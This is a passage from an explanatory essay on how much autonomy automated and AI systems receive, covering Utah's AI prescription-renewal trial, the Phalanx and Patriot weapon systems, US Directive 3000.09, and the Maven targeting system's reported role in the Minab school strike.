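| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | The rest | A random sample of about 10% |

The system moves from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale between the first two phases, and this doesn't require a better model. Doctors still review every decision in the second phase, but they may find a mistake only after the patient has taken the drug.

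The first phase provides limited evidence. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. With 192 drugs, 250 patients would average just over one per drug, so a problem with a rarely prescribed drug might not appear. Dinsmore describes a stricter rule, under which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Several other accounts, including Healthesystems', give 250 patients in total.

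The state has continued to examine the conditions, including whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A record could reveal a medical condition that the patient forgot to mention, but doctors renew some prescriptions without a complete record.

Doctronic's system uses language models, which are more general than the software in the eye test. Utah limited the system's autonomy by restricting its task.

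### Weapons that fire without approval

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming objects, determines which are threats, aims and fires without anyone approving the shot. The crew decides when to use this mode and can stop the gun.

Engineers automated the decision to fire the Phalanx gun because a ship's crew has so little time to react. A missile flying just above the waves may stay hidden behind the horizon until it is about 25 km away, and Phalanx is effective only over roughly the last 1.5 km.

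| Missile speed | Time from the horizon to the ship | Time within the gun's effective range |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 28 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

A sailor might have time to approve a shot at one slow missile, but not at several fast ones arriving together. The gun can help without much knowledge of the world, because radar alone can measure an object's speed and direction, and an object flying straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second is unlikely to be harmless.

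Such a weapon can be dangerous both under human control and in automatic mode. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Four years later, the Phalanx on another frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode when it fired at decoys launched by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the battleship.

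Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the US Army has used since the 1980s, can also fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited defense against a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions.

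With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even very accurate software could cause a disaster. If the software mistook one friendly mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms for nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The task force recommended involving operators more and giving them more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

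Requiring a person's approval would not have been enough. In the Tornado's case, a crew chose to fire after the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. They had about a minute to decide, and the target appeared to be heading toward them.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also pass realistic tests, and their operators need training and a clear way to switch the weapon's functions off.

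The amount of high-level review depends on what a weapon does.

| Type of weapon | Approval required |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Ordinary approval procedures |
| Supervised defence of crewed vehicles, ships or bases against fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles | Ordinary approval procedures |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Approval by three senior officials before formal development, and by three again before use |

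If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, a weapon that attacks only that formation is semi-autonomous. A drone that searched for any tank of a chosen model and attacked it without further approval would need the senior review, because choosing a model is not specific enough.

Supervised defences like Phalanx are exempt from that review, so the directive formally makes time pressure a factor in how much scrutiny a weapon gets. This exemption applies only when they target objects, not people. Smaller exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and some non-lethal weapons, and the directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review.

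In June 2026 the Pentagon told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor mentions a "human in the loop". The "appropriate" human judgement it calls for can mean approving each shot, or only deciding when and where to activate a weapon that chooses its own targets.

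The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year as AI capabilities evolve. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon's website still has the January 2023 version.

US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and noted that the memorandum also aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them, but the government is reconsidering human control explicitly because AI has become more capable.

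AI companies can set limits too, though governments may resist them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

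### Maven and the Minab school strike

Maven, an AI system that the US military uses to find targets, has less formal autonomy than Phalanx. It began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone video. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and can recommend targets, but a person is supposed to approve each strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran.

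On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, an attack on a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. It attributed the attack to the United States and found grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) noted that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

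Maven's part in the strike is less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes they gave: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline is overstated, because AI was only one of these causes and the Pentagon had made no public finding.

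Palantir disputes that its software was to blame and says there is no evidence that it was, according to Outlook India's *Stale Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not an investigation's finding.

Maven also reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

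A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer than that on each. Fourteen teams working in parallel around the clock could spend about 20 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. To judge how carefully people checked the targets, we would need to know how many reviewers there were, how much time they had and how many targets they rejected, and none of these figures is public.

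More time might not have saved the school. If Maven and the approver relied on the same old images, the approver could have studied them for an hour and still missed the error. A recent photograph or an independent list of schools would have been more useful than extra time. Erfan also reports that the Pentagon had cut back an office that worked to protect civilians. If so, the Pentagon removed part of the human oversight through a staffing decision, not because AI had proved able to replace it.

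If someone did approve the strike, as the procedure required, that approval failed to prevent a catastrophic mistake.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in the Somalia campaign and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased after Maven was introduced, but Maven may not have caused the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began.

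The Yeshiva World reports that after Minab, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An automated reviewer could catch an outdated record that a tired person would miss, but only if it had better information than the system it was checking.

Some analysts want stricter treatment of systems like Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting the search for a target to the strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive currently exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if an operator selects its targets, even when software has recommended all of them.

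### What predicts autonomy?

General capability is a poor guide to which of these systems act alone. The table compares them on features that might explain the difference.

| System | Breadth of task | How well testers can measure errors | Time available | What it does without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye test | One disease | Well, against expert grades | Days or weeks | Gives a diagnosis |
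| AI in MASAI | One disease | Well, but some errors take two years to appear | Days or weeks | Chooses one or two human readers |
| Utah prescriptions | Renewals of 192 drugs | Partly, against doctors' decisions | Usually days | Renews prescriptions, after phase 1 |
| General medical model | Almost any clinical question | Well for some questions only | Varies | Gives advice |
| Phalanx | Objects approaching a ship | Fairly well, in live tests | Seconds | Fires |
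| Maven | Many kinds of target | Poorly, if nobody investigates the strike | Minutes to months | Recommends targets |

A narrow task is the most consistent feature of systems that decide or act alone. It makes errors easier to measure and lets designers exclude difficult cases, as the makers of the eye test did. But a narrow task is not enough to remove human review, because MASAI's AI also looks for a single disease and a radiologist still reads every scan. One reason for the difference may be that Sweden already had two radiologists reading each mammogram, while many Americans with diabetes had no annual eye examination.

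Time pressure explains Phalanx's autonomy better than measurable reliability does. Its users accept some risk of a wrong shot because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval. The eye test had no such deadline, so its makers had to show in a trial that it was accurate enough. Maven's users may have wanted to move quickly, but their haste was partly a choice, since many of their targets were buildings that would still have been there an hour later.

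Liability can make autonomy easier to sell, as with the eye test, but does not reliably prevent autonomy. The Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. That gives commanders a reason to check the tool's recommendations, but Palantir does not accept the responsibility that the eye test's manufacturer does.

These six systems are too few and too different to show precisely how much each factor matters. But they are evidence against the idea that the most capable systems necessarily get the most autonomy, since a gun designed in the 1970s can fire without approval while a general medical model usually cannot prescribe medication. The Utah trial, however, shows how a general model could gain autonomy one narrow task at a time. If regulators approved enough of these tasks, the same model might eventually act alone across much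 of medicine without anyone having judged it safe to practise as a doctor.
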